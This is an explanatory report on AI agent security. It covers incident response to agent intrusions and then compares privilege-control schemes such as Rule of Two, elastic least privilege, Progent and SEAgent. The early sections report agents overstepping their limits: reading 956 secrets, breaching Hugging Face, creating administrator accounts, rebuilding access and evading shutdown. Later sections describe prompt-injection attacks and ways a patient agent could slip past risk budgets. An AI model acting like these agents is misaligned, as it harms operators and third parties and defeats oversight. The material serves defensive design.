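Response time has four parts. Detection lasts from the first harmful action until someone receives a signal. Triage lasts until that person knows what the signal means. The decision lasts until someone with authority orders a stop, and shutdown lasts until the agent can no longer act.

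On 19 July, triage and the decision together took five hours and 34 minutes. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. One agent also finished its challenge three minutes before responders began to stop the runs.

An agent can take hundreds of actions in a few hours. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* reconstructs about 17,600 logged actions from 9 to 13 July, an average of about 160 an hour over four and a half days. At this rate, an agent would take about 900 actions in five hours and 34 minutes, and about 80 in half an hour. The actual pace was uneven, with a spike on the third day. The dependency agent in the earlier log worked at a similar speed, making six tool calls in about two minutes, and it would need only one call to publish a bad release.

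Detection usually takes much longer than the other stages. The agents had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days when OpenAI's alert came on 19 July. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. Across the four incidents, each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm.

A single harmful action can be even harder to detect than a long attack. For example, if an agent sends a false report through a public web form and the recipient's spam filter discards it, the operator may never hear of it.

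Unlike the Hugging Face breach, such a case involves no burst of activity. Form submissions look much alike, so a monitor that counts events or compares them with a baseline would probably miss it. A rule against submitting anything to an outside website would catch it, but would also flag every legitimate form.

Shutting down an agent can also be slow. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. At OpenAI, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disable 311 areas of the package server the agents had used for messages. It took until 23 July to shut down the research models' known workloads, and staff found one more copy running on 29 July.

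Stopping the original agents would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. To complete a shutdown, a responder therefore also has to find and remove whatever an agent leaves on shared systems, including any credentials it has copied.

Some responses are much faster. The UK's AI Security Institute contained an agent in about an hour (a later section covers the incident). PyPI removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package about as quickly, but other systems had already installed it.

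### Pausing unless someone can clear the alert

OpenAI has since changed how it handles severe alerts. Its monitors now read the reasoning and actions of agents in training and testing, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most serious alerts, such as one for crossing a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour. If responders cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity.

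Under the new rule, a run stops unless somebody can show that the alert was a mistake. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. The new rule would probably have paused it, if the port sweep counted as severe, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

A responder could still decide that a port sweep in a hacking test is a false positive, since hacking is the purpose of the test. To close this gap, OpenAI would have to define a false positive as activity within the test's permitted limits, and state those limits precisely enough for a tired responder to apply them at night. OpenAI expects its present monitor to give earlier warning, but that may not lead to an early stop, since the port-sweep alert came two weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

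The rule's cost depends on precision. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent and C the cost of pausing a harmless run. Pausing is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

With the code host's precision of 0.94%, a pause is worthwhile only if H is more than 105 times C. If half of all alerts are real, H only has to exceed C. Pausing the dependency agent during a routine update only delays the library's new parser by an hour, but pausing a release that fixes a serious vulnerability leaves users exposed for longer. For OpenAI, a pause on 27 June would have delayed a test. Because it didn't pause, another company was breached and OpenAI had to rebuild its own systems, so a pause would have been justified even if the responders had thought the danger quite unlikely.

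Responders' time may be a tighter limit than the interrupted work. Spending the full 30 minutes on each of 1,000 false alerts a day would take 500 hours, or more than 60 people on eight-hour shifts. The rule can only work for a small class of alerts with a very low false positive rate, and somebody has to decide which alerts belong in it. Responders will learn to clear alerts without looking if the class is too wide, as Axelsson predicted, but a class that is too narrow will leave out the next port sweep.

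*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for human users. Acting on every alert is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies in response. OpenAI's rule sets the same waiting time for all severe alerts, whatever the agent is doing. A shorter wait would suit an agent about to publish a package, while a longer one would do little harm if the agent is only editing its own copy of the code.

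A pause rule also gives outsiders a way to disrupt a project. If text planted in a bug report can make a harmless agent look suspicious, an attacker can repeatedly halt the project's builds, or keep its responders busy while a second agent does the damage. Saving the state of a paused run limits the disruption because the run can resume where it stopped.

Most open-source projects could not apply OpenAI's rule because they have no on-call staff. A library with two volunteer maintainers may go unattended overnight, and an agent working at the pace of the Hugging Face attack could take more than 1,000 actions in that time. OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. A later section covers systems that cut an agent's privileges after an alert. For the library's maintainers, the simplest protection is to hold the dangerous step until one of them is available,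 as staged publishing on npm does.

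## How privilege can scale with the risk of an action

Staged publishing on npm holds only one dangerous step, publishing, until a person is available. An agent can take hundreds of other actions, and asking a person about each would bring back the approval prompts that users accept without reading. An operator therefore has to decide which actions are risky enough to justify a check, a delay or a refusal. Researchers have proposed several ways to turn this decision into rules or prices, but few of the proposals include measured results.

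### What makes an action risky

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) assesses an agent by three measures. Its reachable surface is everything it can access, change or contact. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible once the controls are working. Its maximum completed effect is the worst thing it can bring about before another person or system has to make a decision. If the dependency agent can only open pull requests, its maximum completed effect is a bad pull request. Adding a publishing token raises that to a bad release, although the agent can reach only one more file.

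The risk of an action depends on how far its effects spread and whether anyone can undo it. A release is much riskier than an edit to a working copy because its effects spread further. Reading a file changes nothing, but it can still be risky if the data are sensitive, because nobody can reverse the read the way a maintainer can reverse a merged change in a minute. OpenAI warns that approval before an agent sends a message does not undo an earlier sensitive read or stop the data from leaving by another permitted route.

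The risk of an action also depends on what the agent has read and which permissions it already has. An agent that has read text by strangers may be following instructions injected in that text, so the same request deserves less trust afterwards. An agent that can both access private data and send messages to outsiders can disclose that data, which neither permission alone would allow.

A low-risk action can still be unauthorised. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract, which was not part of the task. A system that uses risk tiers therefore also has to check whether each action is within the scope of the task.

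Here is one reasonable ranking of the dependency agent's actions. "Logged" means the action runs immediately and an offline monitor reviews it later. "Second check" means a blocking monitor has to clear it first.

| Action | Reason for its place | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read an issue or release notes | Changes nothing, but brings strangers' text into the session | Automatic |
| Edit the working copy | The operator can throw the copy away | Automatic |
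| Open a pull request | A maintainer can close it, though the text is public | Logged |
| Install new versions and run the tests on a machine without secrets | Strangers' code runs, but has little to steal | Logged |
| Change a build-job file | Later jobs may run beside passwords and keys | Second check |
| Merge into the main branch | Reversible, but other people build on it at once | Human approval |
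| Publish reviewed code from a new session | Nobody can remove it from users' machines | Human approval |
| Publish from a session that has read strangers' text | An injected instruction may be behind the release | Refused |

The last two rows show the same action in different circumstances. The risk of installing a package can vary just as much. If the publishing token is on the machine, the parser's install script can read it, so the operator should refuse the installation until the token is gone.

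### Risk budgets for people

A table like this has only a few levels, and it treats the first private file an agent reads the same as the fiftieth. The alternative is to assign each access a risk score and limit the total each user can accumulate. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) traces this idea back through two decades of research on human users.

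In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed risk tokens for the intelligence community. One token stood for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document, in electronic form only, for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, which would give people a reason to choose safer access. JASON suggested issuing new tokens every year, and anyone who needed more would have to ask a manager.

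Fuzzy multi-level security followed in 2007. Conventional multi-level security compares a person's clearance with a document's classification and either allows or denies access. The fuzzy version added a middle range in which access was possible at a price that depended on the risk. A related proposal let employees buy and sell risk tokens so that they would know the price of access before paying it.

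Parkinson and colleagues consider budget-aware role-based access control, from 2012 and 2013, the most complete of these designs. In role-based access control, users get permissions through roles, such as "release manager". The budget-aware version gave users a budget that expired at the end of each round and deducted from it when they took on permissions. It deducted more for powerful roles, so users had a reason to take the weakest one that would do. Taking on extra permissions multiplied the deduction, and the multiplier was infinite if they would break separation of duty, the rule that one person may not do both halves of a sensitive job. Users who used up their budget quickly were more likely to be audited.

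The budget-aware version had several problems that its designers recognized. Users would have to think about prices while working, and might waste leftover budget before it expired. Somebody also had to price every task. An agent can compare a hundred prices without getting tired, so Parkinson and colleagues think the idea may suit agents better than people. But fear of an audit does not restrain an agent, so its budget has to be a hard limit.

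### Danger as a property of combinations

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits agents without using prices, based on three properties: whether an agent processes untrustworthy input, whether it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and whether it can change things or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should not work on its own, and needs at least human approval or another reliable check.

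Meta gives the example of an agent that manages email. The agent receives a spam message with instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one property stops the attack. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no private data, or send mail to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft.

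The dependency agent already has two of the properties, because it reads release notes by strangers and opens pull requests. A publishing token would give it the third. A project that follows the rule would keep the token out of any session that reads release notes, and publish from a new session that handles only code a maintainer has reviewed. Meta similarly suggests that the operator of a coding agent with access to production systems filter what the agent reads by author. Such filtering is harder in an open-source project, where outsiders write much of what the agent needs to read.

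The order of an agent's actions can matter too. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet first and then switch to internal data, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate externally when it switches. An injected instruction may still be in its memory, but the agent can no longer send the data out.

The rule is easy to remember, and a project can apply it without calibrating anything. But it covers only the worst results of prompt injection, and Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege. For example, an agent that reads nothing untrustworthy can still delete a production database by mistake. The rule also doesn't distinguish between amounts of access, so an agent that can read one private repository counts as having "access to private data" just as one that can read fifty does.

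### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues combine the Rule of Two with a budget. They begin with the problem of overly broad tokens. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository, which takes two read-only tools. A common type of GitHub token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools that work on every repository the user can access, and 16 of them can make changes. A narrow token would be safer, but the next task may be to fix a build, which requires writing code.

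Under their proposal, called elastic least privilege, the agent's permissions stretch when a task needs more and then return to their earlier size. Three boundaries define how far they can stretch:

- The baseline is what the agent holds all the time, at no cost.
- The envelope is the most the owner allows it to hold without a change of policy.
- The ceiling is a set of actions and combinations that it may never hold, whatever its budget. The organisation's security staff set this.

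An agent can lease any privilege between the baseline and the envelope. A separate program, the issuer, grants the leases and charges for them by the minute. The price has three parts.

The first is the power of the permission. In the example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering (changing settings or deciding who may do what) 9. A lease can last at most 60 minutes divided by the weight, so an agent can hold read access for an hour, write access for 20 minutes and administrative access for less than seven minutes.

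A multiplier then raises the price as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination:

multiplier = 1 / (1 − proximity)

Proximity is the share of a forbidden combination of properties that the session already has. The main such combination is the Rule of Two's three properties. With one of the three, proximity is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, proximity is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. A third would make the formula divide by zero, but the issuer refuses that request before doing the calculation. A session keeps a property even after losing the permission that caused it, because an agent that has read private code may still have it in memory.

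Repeated requests also cost more. Each new lease carries a surcharge factor of 1 plus 0.25 for every earlier request, including refused ones, and the effect of each earlier request halves every 30 minutes. The full rule is:

cost per minute = multiplier × sum of (surcharge factor × weight) over all leases held

Each lease the agent holds draws on a budget that refills continuously. In the example, the budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The issuer grants a new lease only if the budget could cover ten minutes of all the leases the agent would then hold. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every lease, and the agent returns to its baseline privileges.

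### The GitHub example

In the example, a user maintains one public repository, contributes to another, and owns 48 private ones. The agent's baseline lets it read issues in both public repositories. Strangers write those issues, so every session starts with one of the three dangerous properties.

The user asks the agent to fix a failing build in the first public repository. Reading the code has a weight of 1 and adds no new property, so the multiplier stays at 1.5 and the agent uses 1.5 × 1, or 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository has a weight of 3 and lets the agent change things externally. This new property raises the multiplier to 3. Holding read and write access together would use 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units a minute.

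A careful agent reads the code for six minutes before it asks for write access. By then, its earlier request has slightly less effect, so the surcharge factor for writing is about 1.22. The new rate is 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. After six more minutes, the agent finishes the fix and gives up both permissions. It has used 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14, or 93 units. If it had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

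The agent sees these prices when it plans its work, along with the running cost of permissions it isn't using. This is the main difference from earlier agent designs, most of which can refuse a request but don't show the agent that a cheaper plan exists.

In another task, the agent is summarising issues in the second public repository when it reads an injected instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It starts requesting read access to one private repository a minute. Each request uses more of the budget than the last, and total use rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth. The budget cannot support a ninth, so the issuer passes that request to the owner and adds the next 21 to it. The owner gets a single question about 22 private repositories during a job that should involve none. About 18 minutes after the first request, the budget runs out and the agent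 loses access to all eight repositories.

The ceiling prevents the leak, while the budget only reduces how much private code the agent holds and for how long. The agent twice asks to open a public pull request, and the issuer refuses both times because the session has read strangers' text and private code. The second refusal comes after the agent has lost access to the private repositories.

Elastic least privilege is a proposal, and nobody has tried it on a working agent. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to make the mechanism easy to follow and produced the example with a short simulation, which they say is not an empirical result. They do not know whether agents would respond to the prices. By default, agents often choose more powerful tools than they need. In a test they cite, with 544 scenarios, six of 11 agents did so in over 30% of cases. The proposed experiment would compare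 agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer weak permissions, agents that see prices without a budget, and agents with an enforced budget. If only the last group improves, the improvement comes from enforcing the budget, and showing prices adds little.

The ceiling and the budget work without the agent's cooperation, but only if every route to a resource passes through the issuer. The parser's install script would break this condition because the publishing token was already in a file on the machine. The script never had to request a lease, so the issuer would have counted nothing against the budget.

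The sticky properties would also block some legitimate work. For example, an agent that has read public issues would need an exception from the owner, or a trusted way to clean the material for a separate session, to move private code into a public repository. An attacker can also inject an instruction that makes the agent use up its budget so that it can't finish its real task.

### Hiding risky tools until the task needs them

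Risk ratings can also determine which tools an agent can use at each step. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes one such method, called risk-aware causal gating. The agent isn't shown tools it doesn't need yet, and the software around the agent rejects any attempt to call them by name.

They sort tools into three tiers. Low-risk tools only read, or change nothing outside the agent's own work, and have a penalty of 0. Medium-risk tools make reversible changes, such as moving a file, and have a penalty of 1. High-risk tools do something that is irreversible, is visible to outsiders or transfers money, and have a penalty of 4. A tool on the border between two tiers goes in the higher one.

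The method lists what each tool needs and produces, and searches for a route from the present state to the goal. It picks the route with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × sum of the penalties

The operator chooses λ, which sets how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid risk. A single high-risk step scores 1 + 4λ, and a safe route of six steps scores 6. The route with the lower score is preferred, so the safe route is chosen if λ is above 1.25. With the default λ of 2, the risky step scores 9 and the safe route still scores 6.

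Even on the chosen route, a medium-risk or high-risk tool stays hidden until the required authorisation is in place, such as a confirmed recipient for an email. That authorisation must come from a trusted step, such as a user's confirmation, and never from text the agent has read. For the dependency agent, the publishing tool would stay hidden during an ordinary update because no route to the goal requires it. If the maintainers asked for a release, the tool would appear only after one of them had confirmed the version.

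Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 tasks with 100 simulated tools for calendars, email and files. For 80 of the tasks, they injected three versions of an instruction to misuse a high-risk tool. Their simulated agent was a worst case because it obeyed every injected instruction if the tool was available.

| Tools available to the agent | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request's keywords | 100% |
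| Those it had the information to use | 75% |
| Those that came next on the shortest route | 25% |
| The same idea with risk penalties and authorisation | 0% |

The gated agent completed every task at the default setting. With λ at 0.5, it failed half of the tasks that required authorisation because it kept choosing the short, dangerous route, which the gate blocked. For seven commercial and open models, as for the simulated agent, 25% of injections succeeded without the risk rules and none succeeded with them. The gate increased token use by about 17%.

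These are the only measured results among the schemes in this section, and they are less impressive than they look. A model cannot call a tool it isn't offered, so the zero mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The 25% comes from the test's design, since 20 of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut. All seven models misused the tool every time they had it, but the test forced them to pick a tool where their interfaces allowed this, so they may have had little chance to refuse. When Iyer and Babu let injected text forge the authorisation, success returned to 25%. The benchmark also sets a low bar for authorisation. It treats reading a file as the step that establishes approval to delete it, with the approval supposedly coming from verified metadata or the user. In practice, an operator should want a separate confirmation.

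The method would be hard to apply to most coding agents because their main tool is a command line. That one tool can read a file, delete a repository or publish a release, so no single tier fits it. The operator would have to replace it with narrower tools, such as "run the tests" and "open a pull request", and give up some of the flexibility that makes the agent useful.

### Permissions spread over several agents

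The schemes so far mostly rate what a single agent does. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that this misses harm from several agents' combined permissions. Suppose the dependency agent can write to a branch but not publish, and a release agent can publish but never reads release notes. Each agent's permissions are sensible on their own, but if the release agent reads the branch, text that misled the dependency agent can affect a release.

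Parisel proposes reviewing how agents can influence one another, as well as what each may access. The method starts with a tree of the organisation's departments and resources. The distance between two resources, which Parisel calls the compositional blast radius, is

distance = F / 2^(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for how sensitive they are. Two files in one repository are close together. If the repository is two levels down the tree and F is 1.75, their distance is 1.75/32, or 0.055. The branch and the publishing token belong to different services and meet only at the top of the tree, so their distance is 1.75/2, or 0.875.

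One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can send each other messages. The analysis records this influence if the distance between the resources reaches a threshold the owner sets. In Parisel's example, the threshold is 0.219, the distance between the finance and engineering departments. At that threshold, the analysis would record the link between the dependency agent and the release agent.

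A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. Every recorded link must have explicit permission. Any resource an agent can affect, directly or through others, must be within a maximum distance. No group of agents must be able to combine approval with access, or join areas that policy keeps apart. An agent that approves another's access is a risk even if it cannot open the data itself, and an ordinary review of permissions can easily miss this.

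The argument is convincing, but the paper supports it with an invented company rather than a trial. The analysis is deliberately cautious, so a link means only that influence is possible, not that any data flowed, and large organisations might get many of these links. In open software, the bigger obstacle is that nobody has the full tree or a list of the agents. The library's maintainers could analyse their own two agents, but not the agents of the 34 packages they depend on.

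### The UK's advice on autonomy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of unsanctioned behaviour. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should decide how much autonomy an agent needs, and how much risk they will accept, before choosing controls.

The NCSC distinguishes three degrees of oversight, in which a person approves actions before they happen, watches and intervenes if necessary, or stays out of the process entirely. It recommends human oversight and technically enforced controls for higher-risk uses. It also sets out four levels of network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to no external connection, with the model running locally. A similar scale covers how far an agent's machine is separated from other work. The NCSC counts every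 credential an agent can reach as part of the agent's blast radius.

For the dependency agent, this could mean letting it read issues without human involvement but requiring a person to approve every release. The advice also suggests experimenting during office hours first, then extending to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. That would suit a project with two volunteers, who could run the agent only while one of them is at a keyboard. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should regularly reassess whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to their tolerance for risk.

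Sometimes it is best not to use an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by the NCSC and its counterparts in four other countries, tells organisations to consider lower-risk solutions for repetitive tasks. For example, Dependabot can handle any dependency update that only changes a version number, and maintainers could use an agent only when the new version breaks a test.

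As reported, the NCSC's interim advice from August has no formula for matching autonomy to risk, so each organisation has to make that judgement. The NCSC plans to replace the advice with formal guidance.

### Who sets the weights, and how small risks add up

Every scheme here depends on someone's judgement about risk, and each has trouble with some series of harmless-looking actions.

| Scheme | What someone has to set | What a series of actions can get past | Evidence |
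|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | Which input is untrustworthy and which systems are sensitive | Harm spread over separate sessions | Worked examples |
| Elastic least privilege | Weights, labels, budget and ceiling | Brief, well-spaced access | A short simulation |
| Causal gating | A tier and an authorisation for every tool | Low-risk tools that are harmful together | A benchmark by its designers |
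| Least autonomy | The tree, the labels and two thresholds | Repeated use of permitted links | A worked example |

Parkinson and colleagues accept that the absolute weights are arbitrary but argue that their order need not be, since GitHub and other platforms already rank permissions from weak to strong. The ceiling also holds whatever the weights are. Iyer and Babu likewise say that the exact value of 4 is unimportant, as long as one irreversible action counts for more than a few reversible ones.

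However, the order is not always obvious. With weights of 1, 3 and 9, publishing a release would presumably count as writing, and so would pushing to a branch that the maintainers can delete. In a session that has read strangers' text, permission to publish would cost 3 × 3, or 9 units a minute, and a release can take less than a minute, so the price would be trivial. But if the maintainers had labelled the publishing token as sensitive, the session would have all three dangerous properties and the issuer would refuse. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that actions nobody can undo should fall under the ceiling or require approval every time. This is sensible, but it makes pricing useful mainly for moderately risky actions, since the most dangerous ones still need a fixed rule.

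The same action carries different risks in different projects. A bad release does far more damage when thousands of packages depend on the library than when it has ten users. A weight based only on the type of operation ignores this difference. The registry records which packages depend on which, so it could adjust the weight, but a new maintainer might not know which packages depend on theirs. Risk labels also go out of date. OpenAI points out that an update may add write access to a read-only connection to an outside service, and recommends blocking the new ability until someone has reviewed it.

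Elastic least privilege has the best defence against a series of actions that each carry a small charge. It charges for everything the agent holds at the same time, so asking for ten permissions one by one uses at least as much of the budget as asking for them together. But an agent that returns each permission promptly can avoid most of this charge. An agent in the GitHub example could read one private repository for a minute, give up the lease and wait until ten minutes have passed before requesting the next. The surcharge factor never exceeds 1.96, so each repository uses at most 3 × 1.96, or 5.9 units, and the budget refills by up to 50 units between requests. The agent could read all 48 private repositories in about eight hours without interrupting the owner. The agent in the original example got only eight because it kept every lease.

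The ceiling would still stop the patient agent from publishing the code from that session. Parkinson and colleagues also acknowledge that their budget limits exposure rather than harm, because a disclosure takes only seconds. Counting the private repositories read in each session would close this gap, and anomaly detection might too, since summarising a few issues should not take eight hours or involve any private code.

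Iyer and Babu leave the risk from sequences of actions to future work. Their tiers would rate each action in the earlier billing example separately, even though that agent did harm only by posting information it had gathered legitimately. The Rule of Two would have flagged the combination only if some of the customer details came from an untrustworthy source.

Risk is hardest to add up when an agent's actions affect different owners. If one agent opens a pull request in each of 500 projects, every maintainer receives one small, reversible proposal and can't count the other 499 against the agent. The code host could keep a risk budget for each account, but an operator with many accounts would get a separate budget for each.

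## Granting, enforcing and withdrawing privileges

A risk rating takes effect only when a program acts on it. That program must receive the agent's request, decide whether to grant it, and make sure the permission ends when the task does.

### From request to expiry

Suppose the dependency agent has adapted the library to parser 4.2 and needs to push its branch to GitHub. In the design by Parkinson and colleagues, the request goes through five steps:

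1. **Request.** The agent asks for permission to write to the library's repository. So far it can only read.
2. **Decision.** The issuer compares the request with the owner's policy and with what the agent has already held in this session. It records the answer in a log that accepts new entries but no changes.
3. **Credential.** If the policy allows the request, the issuer creates a token that covers this one repository and stops working after, say, 20 minutes. The token goes to the software that runs the agent's tools.
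4. **Enforcement.** GitHub checks the token on every call, along with any rules of its own, such as a ban on pushing directly to the main branch.
5. **Expiry.** The agent gives up the permission when it finishes, or the lease runs out. Either way, the agent can only read again.

Parkinson and colleagues trust the issuer, the resource's own checks, the stored policies and the log, but assume that the agent, any sub-agents and the tool software may all be hostile. Malicious tool software can use everything its token permits, so the token's scope and lifetime limit the damage. A copied token stops working within 20 minutes.

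### Why the decision belongs outside the model

A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work for the rest to be safe. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a processor feature that stops memory marked as data from being run as code. Other defences can build on this feature because it works every time, whereas a language model offers only a statistical guarantee.

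An agent that approves its own requests bases the decision on the same text that led it to ask. If the release notes contain an injected instruction to publish, that instruction can lead the agent both to request the publishing token and to grant the request. Overreach causes a similar problem without an attacker, because an agent that thinks a release would help its user will probably think it should have permission to publish.

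A model can still help write the policy, as long as ordinary code limits what its draft can change. Christodorescu and colleagues call for policy languages that let a program work out how a new rule would change an agent's overall privileges.

### Progent: policies that narrow by themselves

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with such a language. The system sits between an agent and its tools. Each rule in its policy names a tool, sets conditions on the inputs, and allows or forbids matching calls. The system blocks any call that no rule covers and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can try something else.

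In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. This task requires three more tools, so the policy widens. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

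A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Its proposals may draw on text by strangers, so Progent checks each one before it takes effect. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change is a narrowing if the old policy, P, already allowed every call that the new policy, P′, allows. To check this, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

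For the dependency agent, the first policy might allow it to read the dependency list, fetch web pages, edit the working copy, run the tests and open a pull request. After the agent reads the list, the policy could narrow "fetch web pages" to the sites of the 34 packages. If instructions injected into release notes then caused the policy model to add "publish a release", the solver would detect the expansion and pass it to the maintainers.

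Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with injected instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB covers ten other kinds of agent. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
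| AgentDojo, a careful person reviews the first policy and each expansion | 0% |
| ASB, no defence | 70.3% |
| ASB, every expansion approved automatically | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Progent also lowered the attack success rate for models that already resisted most attacks, from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver's check never stopped anything, and the headline figure of 1.0% does not test the solver's guarantee. The figure shows instead that GPT-4o wrote good policies and was hard to fool. Denying every expansion made the agents slightly safer. The 0% result assumes a reviewer who never gives the agent unrestricted use of a sensitive tool and always rejects a malicious recipient.

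Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would get few requests. But the updates came mostly from short office tasks, and a coding agent that keeps discovering new work could need more expansions.

A policy that is too narrow makes the agent fail or ask for approval, while one that is too broad allows harmful calls even when the check works correctly. In ASB, most of the successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and the policy model allowed them. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped all of these attacks. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when writing policies, and that Progent's guarantees depend on policies being correct and complete.

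Progent also cannot stop harm done within the permissions a task needs. The dependency agent must be able to install packages, so Progent correctly allows the install call. If the parser's install script then reads the publishing token, it does so without another tool call for Progent to check.

### SEAgent: labels and flows of information

Progent checks each call against the current policy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which also checks how information reached the agent. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which administrators set rules that the programs subject to them cannot change.

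Someone first labels every tool. The labels state what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its effects are, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is personal. As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Before each tool call, it searches the graph for forbidden patterns. Ji and colleagues wrote four policies by hand:

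- After untrusted text arrives from an external tool, the agent may not write or execute anything of moderate or high sensitivity.
- Highly sensitive personal data may not lead to an outgoing email.
- Text from an untrusted database may not lead to any action above low sensitivity.
- An untrusted agent may not cause such an action either, even by asking a trusted agent to do it.

The last policy addresses the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program misuses its privileges at the request of a less trusted one. In one case, a web-search agent with hidden instructions and no access to the front door's smart lock asks the smart-lock agent to open the door. SEAgent blocks the action because the graph contains a path from the untrusted agent to the lock.

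SEAgent's restrictions on the dependency agent depend on how the maintainers label its tools. Release notes are untrusted external text, so if the publishing tool is labelled highly sensitive, SEAgent would block publishing from any session that has read them. Opening a pull request is also a write. If the maintainers label it moderately sensitive, the agent can read release notes or submit its update, but not both in the same session. If they label it low sensitivity, the agent can do both, but an injected instruction can influence what it submits.

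SEAgent stopped every attack in Ji and colleagues' tests. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, compared with 0.8% against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart. The confused deputy test was a single case study because no large benchmark existed.

Ji and colleagues measured task completion on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. In a version that merges each conversation into one request, SEAgent completed 74.7% of single-tool tasks correctly, compared with 70.3% for the unprotected agent, but only 71.3% of two-tool tasks, compared with 79.3%. When SEAgent also used its memory system, which selects what to carry over from earlier requests, its score on two-tool tasks was 50.0%, compared with 74.4%. They describe the overall difference as modest (68.3% against 73.0%), but it would probably not seem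 modest to an operator whose tasks resemble the two-tool ones.

SEAgent raised only two false alarms. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled untrusted, and then tried to save a health record or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would remove the false alarms, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also let attackers plant instructions there that SEAgent would not flag. Public issue trackers pose the same problem for coding agents.

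| | Progent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | A model for each task, and people for any fixed rules | People write general policies; a model proposes labels and people check them |
| A call that no rule covers | Blocked | Allowed |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 1.0%, or 0% with a careful reviewer | 0% |
| What a bad rule does | A broad rule permits an unneeded tool | A wrong label opens or closes a whole class of actions |

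The difference in the second row matters when there is no attack. Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its privileges only if hostile input prompts it to, so they don't account for an agent that overreaches on its own. If the dependency agent found a token and decided to publish a release before reading any outside text, no SEAgent policy would match, and the release would go ahead. Progent would block it unless the task's policy allowed publishing. An operator who forgets a rule in Progent will notice because the agent stops working, but a missing SEAgent policy may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

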